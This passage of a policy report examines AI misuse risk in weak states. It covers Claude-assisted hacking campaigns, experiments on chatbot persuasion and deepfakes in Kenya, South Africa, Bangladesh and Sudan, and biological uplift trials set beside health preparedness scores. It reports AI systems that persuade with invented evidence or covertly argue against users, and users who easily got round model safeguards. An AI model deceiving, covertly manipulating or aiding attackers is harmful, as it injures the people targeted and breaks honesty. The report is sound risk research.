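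There is less evidence from poorer countries. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese hacking group had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam, a lower-middle-income country. The group had apparently broken into telephone companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture, and Claude had helped at most stages of the attacks. Anthropic did not say what the group had taken. The group probably could have managed without Claude, though more slowly, since Chinese groups were breaking into networks in South-East Asia long before chatbots existed.

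Three months later Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a larger campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers, who had used Claude against about 30 targets worldwide, including government agencies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were in poor states.

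Researchers at Amazon found a cruder and wider campaign in early 2026. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls (the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet) in more than 55 countries. With so many countries involved, some victims may well have been in low-capacity states. The count does not show how many of the devices belonged to governments or what the group did once inside.

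No well-documented AI case so far involves a government in a low-income country. Mexico is a large middle-income state with a space agency and a sophisticated central bank. The AI cases therefore provide little direct evidence about the weakest states.

### How attacks become known

Costa Rica could not have kept the attack secret, because importers noticed at once that they could not clear their goods. Copying data is much harder to notice. In Mexico, the attacker left records where anyone could find them, including long conversations with Claude, and Gambit found them while testing new ways to look for hackers. If the attacker had been more careful, Gambit would have found nothing, and the tax authority might still not know about the attack.

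The Chinese campaign against 30 targets came to light only because Anthropic monitors how people use Claude. Check Point Research points out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others confirm the story, and that some independent researchers disputed it. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer sees what they ask it to do. Claude and ChatGPT appear in nearly all the documented cases partly because the companies that make them can monitor their use. Anyone who judged by these cases alone would conclude that models on company servers are the main danger and pay too little attention to open-weight models.

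Governments have reasons to disclose little about cyberattacks. In a brief statement in December 2025, Mexico's government said only that it was investigating breaches at various institutions. Academic research supplies little of the missing information. Vergara Cobos notes that over 90 per cent of the literature on the economic effects of cyber incidents looks only at the United States.

More than half of developing countries have at least one publicly disclosed incident a year that affects critical infrastructure. That means dozens of cases every year, most of which nobody has described in detail. The cases that are written up are probably worse than average, so they exaggerate the typical loss. They also include few failed attempts, which makes attackers look more successful than they are.

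### Chance of success, size of loss and length of recovery

These cases tell us almost nothing about the chance of success, because few of them include how often the attackers failed. The success rate in the Mexican case is unknown because nobody has published how many institutions the attacker tried, only that nine were breached. The exception is the campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which most attempts failed even though the hackers were capable and had a strong model.

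Faster attacks are a better reason to expect AI to raise the success rate. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?* that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A ministry that takes a month to install updates would usually have finished before attacks began in 2018, but now it usually would not. AI did not cause all of this acceleration, and these averages hide a lot of variation between flaws.

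The evidence on losses is better, although it comes mostly from attacks without AI. Costa Rica lost at least a few tenths of a per cent of GDP, and perhaps much more. In both Costa Rica and Ireland, the damage was several times the ransom that Conti had demanded, so ransoms are a poor guide to harm. The AI-assisted intrusions have so far led mainly to stolen data, and none has visibly stopped a government from working, perhaps because the attackers wanted information. An attacker with the same access to Mexico's tax authority could have locked its files. Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks to fall on small and foreign firms, which lack both security staff and access to the best defensive models. The same seems plausible for small ministries, but no documented case yet confirms it.

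Recovery took months in Costa Rica and Ireland, but about one month in Vanuatu, the poorest and smallest of the three. A small government has fewer computers to rebuild, and its staff may remember how to work on paper. Low capacity therefore does not always mean a longer recovery, at least while a country still has few services online and a neighbour such as Australia is willing to send people to help. Albania had already closed many of its in-person service counters when it was attacked, and a government that does the same cannot provide those services until it restores its computers.

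## Experiments and election studies on AI-made disinformation

Unlike an intrusion into a ministry's network, *disinformation*, which is false or misleading material spread deliberately, does damage only if people see it, believe it and act on it. In the expected-harm formula, each viewing counts as an attempt, the chance of success is the share of viewers who change their minds, and the loss depends on what they do next, such as voting differently or attacking a neighbour. Experiments mostly measure whether people change their minds. Researchers pay participants to watch a video or talk to a chatbot, so they don't test whether a propagandist could get people's attention, and they rarely learn how participants behave later.

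### Persuasion by chatbots

Once people are paying attention, AI persuades them better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the side they argued for, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters with three weeks' notice moved people about 8 points, and professional canvassers about 7. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

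The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply and answered within a second. When the researchers limited one version to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. A propagandist therefore loses little persuasive power by letting a model invent its evidence. Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again.

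Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views when they mostly choose their own topics. The 3,160 participants, registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. One group then used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

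The hidden campaign had less effect than the open conversation partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third had encountered the topic. They then added an economics story and suggested questions to the site, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. Low exposure does not explain the whole difference, and a passing remark evidently persuades less than a sustained argument. On a broader scale of three questions, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign. Even if the 60 per cent who encountered the topic account for all of the hidden campaign's effect, their average shift was only about a sixth of that from one open conversation.

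Neither study covers a low-capacity state. Chatbots would probably reach fewer people there, because AI use is still low, and a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, as the researcher David Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). But AI can also be inserted into conversations that people are already having. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use it to exchange messages with voters. Nobody has measured how well this works on first-time internet users in Niger.

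### Experiments in Kenya and South Africa

Experiments in poorer countries have tested *deepfakes* (realistic images, audio or video made with AI) more than conversations with AI. In *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Wack and Prochaska, 2026), 7,000 people in Kenya watched a fake clip of presidential candidates discussing their part in an invented corruption scheme, alongside comments from supposed viewers. When the comments did not mention that the video was artificial, support for the targeted politician fell. Sceptical comments partly restored it. Respondents dismissed deepfakes more readily when the target was a candidate they supported.

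This is good evidence that a deepfake can damage a politician's reputation in a lower-middle-income country, at least for a few minutes. It also suggests that ordinary users can do some of the moderation where platforms employ few moderators. But a propagandist might exploit the same mechanism by using AI to post comments that appear to come from people who believe the video.

Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, found weaker effects in South Africa. Groups that want independence for the Western Cape, a cause associated with the province's white minority, had used AI to create non-white spokespeople for their advertisements. The researchers copied one of these advertisements and gave it a Black, white or Coloured presenter ("Coloured" is South Africa's official term for a community of mixed ancestry). Among the 875 residents whose answers they analysed, changing the presenter's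 ethnicity had no statistically significant effect on support for independence. Black participants who saw the Black presenter thought that more of their fellow residents supported independence, but were not clearly warmer towards it themselves. Labelling the video as AI-generated made no difference.

The design compares one artificial presenter with another, so it doesn't show whether an AI advertisement works better than one with a paid actor. The participants came from an online survey panel, had an average age of 31 and rated their own digital skills highly. *Russian Disinformation in Kenya* describes a further planned experiment with a similarly narrow sample of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 40 in Nairobi and other towns. They will read posts about genetically modified crops and about joining the Russian military, but there are no results yet. None of these experiments provides much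 evidence about older villagers, and neither Kenya nor South Africa is among the world's weakest states.

### AI content in recent elections

The civil society alliance CIVICUS (2025) concluded that the "deepfake election" many researchers and journalists had predicted for 2024 did not happen, although it believes that AI fakes and simpler ones together continue to erode trust. Counts from South Asia show that AI content was rare in 2024 and may since have become more common. Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* gives figures from WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh and from a Google-supported fact-checking project. For Bangladesh, Asia News Network's *Misinformation in Bangladesh rose by 30 percent in 2025* covers the year before the February 2026 election, and Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* covers the campaign and the week after the vote.

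| Place and period | What researchers counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 election (Tech Policy Press) | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | 1% |
| India, 2024 election (Tech Policy Press) | Stories that a fact-checking project reviewed | 2% |
| Bangladesh, 2025 (Asia News Network) | More than 4,000 fact-checks | About 10% |
| Bangladesh, December 2025 to February 2026 (Raso) | False election stories that nine organisations debunked | About 12% |

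Better and cheaper tools probably explain some of the increase, but the countries and methods differ, and fact-checkers choose what to check. The last row amounts to only about 70 items. Md. Touhidul Islam of the research group Dismislab reports that the group found more than 800 AI-generated videos in the first half of January 2026. Some showed invented voters praising a party, without the label that Meta requires. Fact-checkers can't easily refute such praise, so counts of debunked stories can miss much of the AI material in a campaign.

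Much AI-made propaganda may not be meant to deceive. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. Deceptive deepfakes were rarer than the fact-checkers and journalists had expected. Indian campaigns often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. AI helped more with translating messages and with rewording the same post many times so that it seemed to come from many people. Fear of legal trouble would restrain campaigns less where courts rarely enforce the law, and it hardly restrains foreign governments anywhere.

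A low share of AI content is also a poor measure of the damage a single fake can do. In December 2025 a gunman shot Osman Hadi, an activist in Dhaka. Three days later, a photograph seemed to show a political figure sitting with the alleged attacker. Fact-checkers found it was AI-generated, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026). In such a tense situation, one picture could put a person's life at risk, even though it would add only one item to a count of false stories.

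*AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) examines 22,384 messages in 47 politically active groups to trace how such material spreads. One deepfake showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the governing African National Congress won, and another showed Donald Trump endorsing uMkhonto weSizwe, a new party. The Trump video passed from one large group to five others through three people who belonged to several of them. Members trusted videos from friends and group administrators, and often rejected corrections as propaganda or foreign interference.

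Gondwe reports more than 158,000 views of the Trump video but warns that WhatsApp does not allow precise counts of viewers. The study does not measure votes. uMkhonto weSizwe won nearly 15 per cent in its first national election, but its leader, former president Jacob Zuma, already had a large following. People who shared the video in the party's own groups probably already supported the party. The WhatsApp messages show that deepfakes circulated and that party supporters welcomed them, but not that the deepfakes changed the election result.

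### Real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan

Some of the most direct evidence from a state in collapse comes from Sudan, where the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, found that most false material about the war was text or real footage with a misleading caption. There have been a few AI fakes, including recordings that imitated the voices of former president Omar al-Bashir and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan.

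In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to plan an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed analysed 106 of the most popular comments and found that 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent trust. Few commenters gave AI as their reason for distrust. More often they distrusted the presenter, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what the general seemed to be ordering. Mohamed concludes that the commenters' politics protected them more than any skill at spotting fakes, so a fake that suited their politics might well have convinced them.

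The opposite mistake, taking real videos for fakes, may have been more common. Supporters of the army spread a rumour that the RSF's leader, Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him were AI fakes. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47 per cent disbelieved the video or were unsure about it. The rumour could cause this doubt without anyone making a deepfake, because people knew deepfakes existed.

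Politicians can use the same doubt to escape blame, a benefit researchers call the *liar's dividend*. This does not always work. When the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an embarrassing recording as AI-generated in July 2023, 91 per cent of the comments that Mohamed analysed rejected his claim. Many pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not imitate. That argument was sensible in 2023, but newer tools have made it much weaker.

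These are small samples of popular comments on X, and people do not always write what they believe. The samples also exclude the many Sudanese who have no internet or have fled their homes. Mohamed did not try to measure whether any fake or rumour led to killings.

There is even less evidence about more automated campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia from *AI swarms*, groups of AI agents that run many accounts, coordinate them and adapt to people's reactions. The researchers found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were carrying out influence operations at scale. They describe how swarms could infiltrate online communities and fake a consensus, but present this as a near-future scenario. The insurgency scenario in the argument for counting the least protected countries is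 also still conjecture.

### Moderation, trust and reach

Weak states have some clear disadvantages in fact-checking, but it depends at least as much on a free press and donors as on state capacity. Beam Reports is the only Sudanese organisation in the programme through which Meta labels posts that fact-checkers have found false. According to Mohamed, platforms spend little of their safety budgets on poorer regions, and X cooperates less with Sudanese fact-checkers than Meta and YouTube do. But in Bangladesh, where the government collects little tax, nine organisations were checking political claims during the country's election.

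More fact-checkers might also help less than one would hope. South Africa has well-established fact-checkers, but many of the WhatsApp groups Gondwe studied ignored them. WhatsApp also encrypts private messages, so moderators cannot read them even in rich countries. Living in a country that platforms moderate carefully is therefore probably less of an advantage on WhatsApp than on Facebook or TikTok.

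Another difficulty is that developers have tested model safeguards less in many lower-resource languages than in English. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that gaps in African-language training data may affect both influence campaigns and the response to them. These gaps may offer some protection for now, because a model that writes Tigrinya badly will produce clumsy propaganda in it. That protection will fade as models improve. A propagandist can use a better model the day it is released, but a platform still has to find moderators who know the language and the local politics.

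Of the factors on this list, recent violence probably adds the most to the danger, because a false story does the most harm where people are ready to act on it. The clearest example, which did not involve AI, is the Rwandan genocide of 1994. *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026) recounts how a radio station told killers whom to find and directed them to roadblocks. About 800,000 people died in a hundred days, although researchers still dispute how many of the killings the broadcasts caused.

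The Rwandan case also supports the main reason to doubt that AI will make things much worse, that older methods are cheap and already work. In India's 2024 election and in Sudan's war, most fakes were old footage, false captions or simple edits. In American experiments, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found people about as likely to believe false text or audio as a deepfake video. If that holds elsewhere, a model that makes slightly better fake videos adds little risk. A model that can hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once in Hausa or Amharic could add more, because no propagandist could previously afford that many.

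Limited internet access provides some protection too. Ohamadike cites a survey of nearly 51,000 people in 38 African countries, in which 59 per cent got news from the radio at least a few times a week, more than from any other source. The German broadcaster DW reports that internet access is also prohibitively expensive in many African countries. But fakes can also reach people offline. Sudan's national television broadcast an AI-generated recording of Hemedti that a member of the public had made, and Mohamed notes that such stories spread through households by word of mouth. A radio presenter with no time to check a clip could give it a far larger audience than it had on Facebook.

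Distrust of the media helped Sudanese commenters reject the fake recording of al-Burhan, but it also led others to reject real videos of Hemedti. A population that believes nothing is hard to deceive but also hard to warn about an outbreak or an attack. This loss of trust may harm a weak state more than any particular lie, though nobody has yet shown how much of it AI has caused.

### Censorship and internet shutdowns

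Governments can also do harm in the name of fighting disinformation. Sudan's cybercrime law sets a penalty of four years in prison, flogging or both for false information online that is intended to "diminish the prestige of the state". A court could use this law as easily against a journalist who reports a massacre as against someone who posts a deepfake. In Kenya, where protesters have used AI to make songs and satirical videos, DW reports that the government has tightened its control of social media.

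Such measures may be popular. *Others Are More Impacted by "Fake News"!* (Mudavadi and Zhang, 2026) surveyed 883 Kenyans online and found that they tended to think false news affected others more than themselves. Someone who believes this can support censorship without expecting to lose anything. Warnings about AI could strengthen the belief, even if few deepfakes are circulating.

Some governments go further and block social networks or the whole internet. Sri Lanka blocked major social networks after the Easter bombings of 2019, citing false reports. Gabon cut internet access on the day of its election in August 2023, citing false information and calls for violence, and army officers overthrew the government four days later. Both governments justified their actions without AI, but convincing deepfakes would make the next shutdown easier to justify. A shutdown may slow a rumour that is getting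 people killed, but it also stops mobile payments, keeps families from finding out whether relatives are safe, and prevents fact-checkers from reaching people who have already heard the rumour.

A government that asks for help against disinformation may also be producing it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* describes how African autocrats now use at home the methods that foreign powers developed to interfere abroad. Many of the posts glorifying Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, come from outside the country, so it is hard to tell who is behind them. Schroeder and colleagues describe how digital influence in Ethiopia can become part of a state effort to manage public opinion. In countries like these, AI companies would probably do more good by giving detection tools to independent fact-checkers than to the information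 ministry.

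## Biological misuse: uplift trials and health preparedness scores

AI might also help somebody start an epidemic. No publicly documented biological attack has involved help from AI, so researchers have to estimate the danger indirectly. Trials of *uplift* measure how much AI improves a person's ability to do harmful biological work, or harmless work that needs the same skills. Health preparedness scores rate how well a country could detect and contain an outbreak. Researchers seldom combine the two measures, although expected harm depends on both uplift and preparedness.

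### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. Neither group received any scientific instruction.

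Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before getting stuck, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

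The result surprised most of the specialists and skilled forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and took part in the trial. Several then lowered their estimates of the risk. One explanation was *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain only by doing laboratory work.

A later analysis makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and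 then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) completed the task.

The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

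### Written tests and trained users

AI helps novices much more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had at most 30 minutes per question.

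The study was small, and the researchers assigned only some participants at random. These weaknesses probably do not explain such a large difference. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so people with more practice might gain more. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two trials suggest that a high score on a written test is a poor guide to what a novice could produce. They do not show that AI is three times as useful on paper, because accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory are different measures. Developers will often have no better evidence than written tests when they decide whether to release a model. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while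 it was running. METR considers such delays tolerable if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, but a company cannot do that once a model's weights are public.

Developers also run their own trials, usually with few participants. To test its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a plan for producing a virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any of which would have made it fail. The 12 biologists who used the new model made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Every plan contained at least one. Ten biologists using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 errors, but a group using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, which may have helped, but its lower average also suggests that trials this small cannot rank models reliably.

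Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial designed to measure marginal risk by comparing novices using the new model, Beam, with novices using an existing model, Kimi K3. For a release decision, Kimi K3 is a better baseline than the internet alone, because an attacker could have used it anyway. But the participants only wrote plans, and there were too few of them for a statistically significant result.

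Complete novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Similarly, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. That month, Anthropic also disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Five cases cannot show how common such use is, but these users were already trained.

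Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic now treats its most capable models as if they could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological or chemical weapons.

The same capability can help defenders, perhaps most where specialists are scarce. In another of Anthropic's tests, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists. Only five teams took part, and planning a response is easier than carrying one out. Still, a ministry with only one general microbiologist could benefit greatly from such help.

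None of these trials reproduced conditions in a low-capacity state. Hong and colleagues gave people a stocked laboratory with reliable equipment, which an attacker in Niger or Haiti would first have to find or build. The risk of an attack also need not rise in proportion to uplift in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak, an event with very few precedents, would be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift.

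### What the preparedness scores measure

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index covers 195 countries. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, produce it from publicly available information. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the first edition used 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider *risk environment*, which includes political stability and the quality of government.

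In the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a government invites outside experts to visit and agree with national officials on scores from 1 to 5 for capacities such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. The experts can see things that no public document mentions, but countries take part voluntarily and in different years, so averages by income group would mix old and new scores. JEE scores mostly agree with those of the Global Health Security index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

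Scores in the 2021 GHS Index, which researchers were still using in 2026, range from 16 to about 76 out of 100. The average was 65.8 in the high-income region and 32.9 in sub-Saharan Africa (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*). Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a smaller gap, with averages of 57.9 in advanced economies and 47.4 in emerging ones, but their sample of 59 countries with complete monthly death records excludes most of the poorest. The gap between their two groups was widest in the risk environment, the category closest to state capacity.

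### How the scores did against COVID-19

The United States had the highest GHS score when the pandemic began, and then reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. Early studies also found more reported deaths per person in countries with higher scores. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) notes that most published tests concluded that the index had failed. Later studies found the opposite relationship, including *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022), which covered major European Union countries and Britain. In the table, a positive correlation means that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

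| Researchers | Deaths counted | Correlation with the GHS score |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths per million people, first half of 2020 | +0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths per person, early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths per person, by July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths per person, 2020–2021 | +0.11 (possibly chance) |
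| Ledesma and colleagues | The same excess deaths, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

Part of the reversal is due to timing. Goldschmidt used reported deaths throughout and compared only European countries, most of which count deaths well, yet the correlation changed sign within about a year. A likely reason is that the virus first reached countries with many international travellers, which also tend to have high scores.

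Under-reporting matters more in comparisons that include poor countries. A country that tests few people and seldom records a cause of death will report few COVID-19 deaths however many people die. Ledesma and colleagues cite research finding that the true toll in countries with weak surveillance was often 50 to 100 times the reported toll. They therefore used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths from all causes beyond the number normally expected.

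Age made the largest difference in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and rich countries have more of them. They calculated how many people would have died in each of 183 countries if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate, then divided the actual excess deaths by this number. Suppose the expected number is 40,000 in an old, rich country and 10,000 in a young, poor one of the same size. If 40,000 people die in the first and 30,000 in the second, the rich country has more deaths, but its ratio is 1 and the poor country's is 3, so the poor country did much worse for its age structure.

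On this measure, sub-Saharan Africa had an average ratio of 2.85, compared with 1.79 for the world. Each additional five points on the GHS Index was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower, even after the researchers adjusted for income per person. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same reversal. A GHS score 10 per cent higher was associated with about 3 per cent more reported deaths after 300 days. The same difference in score was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths once the researchers corrected for missing data, and 10 per cent fewer once they also adjusted for age. Only the last of these results was close to statistical significance. JEE scores had a stronger relationship with deaths, especially the scores for detection.

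The dispute is not over, because the result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship did not hold. They say this is because those estimates depend more on reported deaths and so understate the toll in poor countries. That is reasonable, but where most deaths go unrecorded, every estimate comes from a statistical model. If a model assumes that weak health systems lead to more deaths, it will produce some of the correlation by itself. Researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, also helped carry out the study, according to the GHS Index website.

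Countries with higher preparedness scores may have lost fewer lives because they are richer and better run, rather than because they were prepared. Jang and colleagues found fewer excess deaths in higher-scoring countries in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship mostly disappeared when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect a country's broader capacity. However, each group had so few countries that they could have missed a moderate effect.

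The details of the 2023 study support their view. Ratings of government effectiveness correlated at −0.60 with age-adjusted deaths, compared with −0.12 for rehearsing response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. A general measure of how well a country is governed may therefore be more useful for an outbreak than a list of its health plans. This is some of the best evidence that state capacity matters to biological risk, although it depends on the disputed death estimates.

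Evidence from the weakest states is thinner. *The role of universal health coverage and global health security nexus* found no association between GHS scores and COVID-19 deaths within Africa, but it used the deaths that governments reported, which are least reliable there. Geography could also outweigh preparedness. New Zealand's public health research centre PHCC reports no meaningful relationship between the scores and excess deaths on islands. Vanuatu, for example, closed its borders and had no community outbreak until March 2022. A state with few doctors can sometimes keep a disease out this way, at least while it can manage without visitors.

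### Contagion and the interests of other countries

A biological weapon that doesn't spread from person to person harms mainly the people it reaches directly. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and caused no epidemic. A similar attack in a weak state might kill more of its victims for lack of treatment, but it would put people elsewhere in no additional danger. The reasons to protect the country would then be moral, as they are with most cyberattacks on a small ministry.

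A contagious disease is different because, as Anthropic points out, a virus could spread far beyond the attacker's first target. This makes delay very harmful. If each case leads to two new ones every five days, ten initial cases produce 160 new ones on day 20 and about 10,000 on day 50. Health workers might be able to trace the contacts of 160 people, but are unlikely to manage it for 10,000. A country that takes a month longer to notice an outbreak may lose the chance to stop it, both at home and in other countries.

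This gives other countries a selfish reason to help. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a dangerous outbreak starts in a certain weak state, and a 40 per cent chance that it then gets out of control and costs other countries $100 billion. If better laboratories and surveillance cut the chance of losing control to 30 per cent, the rest of the world would save an expected $100 million a year. The numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning, a developer that cared only about its own country would still have to count weak surveillance abroad.

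The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a natural outbreak, shows how dangerous a disease can be in weak states. It also shows that general measures of weakness can miss the specific capacity a country needs, as they do for Bangladesh and cyclones. The disease began to spread in Guinea in December 2013, and nobody identified it until the following March. It reached Liberia and Sierra Leone, and killed more than 11,000 people across the region. In July 2014 an infected traveller took it to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Nigeria's government collects very little tax for the size of its economy, yet it stopped the country's outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths, using staff and methods from its campaign against polio.

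Weak states also differ in how quickly they would spread a disease to other countries. An outbreak in a remote district of Chad may go unnoticed for weeks but reach few travellers, whereas one in London or Dubai could reach several continents before doctors recognised the first case. The country most likely to lose control of an outbreak is not always the one from which it would spread fastest. The greatest danger to other countries may come from large, well-connected cities in countries with poor surveillance.

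### Where attackers might work and strike

People who want to make a biological weapon could be drawn to weak states, where the government has little control over some of the territory and few officials to inspect laboratories. Before 2001, al-Qaeda set up a laboratory in Afghanistan to work on anthrax, though it never produced a usable weapon. But laboratory work needs electricity, equipment and supplies, which are easier to get in a rich country. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and still failed to make effective biological weapons in the early 1990s. Gandhi and colleagues include both extremist groups and access to materials among their indicators of vulnerability, and a weak state may have many such groups but little access to the materials.

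AI could change this balance in either direction. Where trained biologists are rare, a model gives an armed group advice it could not otherwise get. But the same group would still lack a laboratory, so better advice might make no difference. None of the uplift trials can settle this, because the participants in the laboratory trial had everything they needed except knowledge and skill.

It is also unclear how often attackers would choose weak states as targets. An insurgent group in such a state can already do great damage with guns and explosives, and a contagious disease would probably infect its own supporters. A foreign terrorist group looking for attention would have more reason to strike the capital of a rich country. But an attacker who wanted a disease to spread unnoticed might prefer a place with poor surveillance. There have been too few attempts to tell which of these considerations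 would usually matter most, and the publicly known ones took place without modern AI.

The choice of target would matter less to weak states in an attack with a contagious weapon than it does in a cyberattack. A virus released in New York could reach Kinshasa within days, but the treatments might arrive much later. By the end of 2021, a year after COVID-19 vaccination began, most people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries.

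## Who received restricted AI capabilities and warnings in 2026

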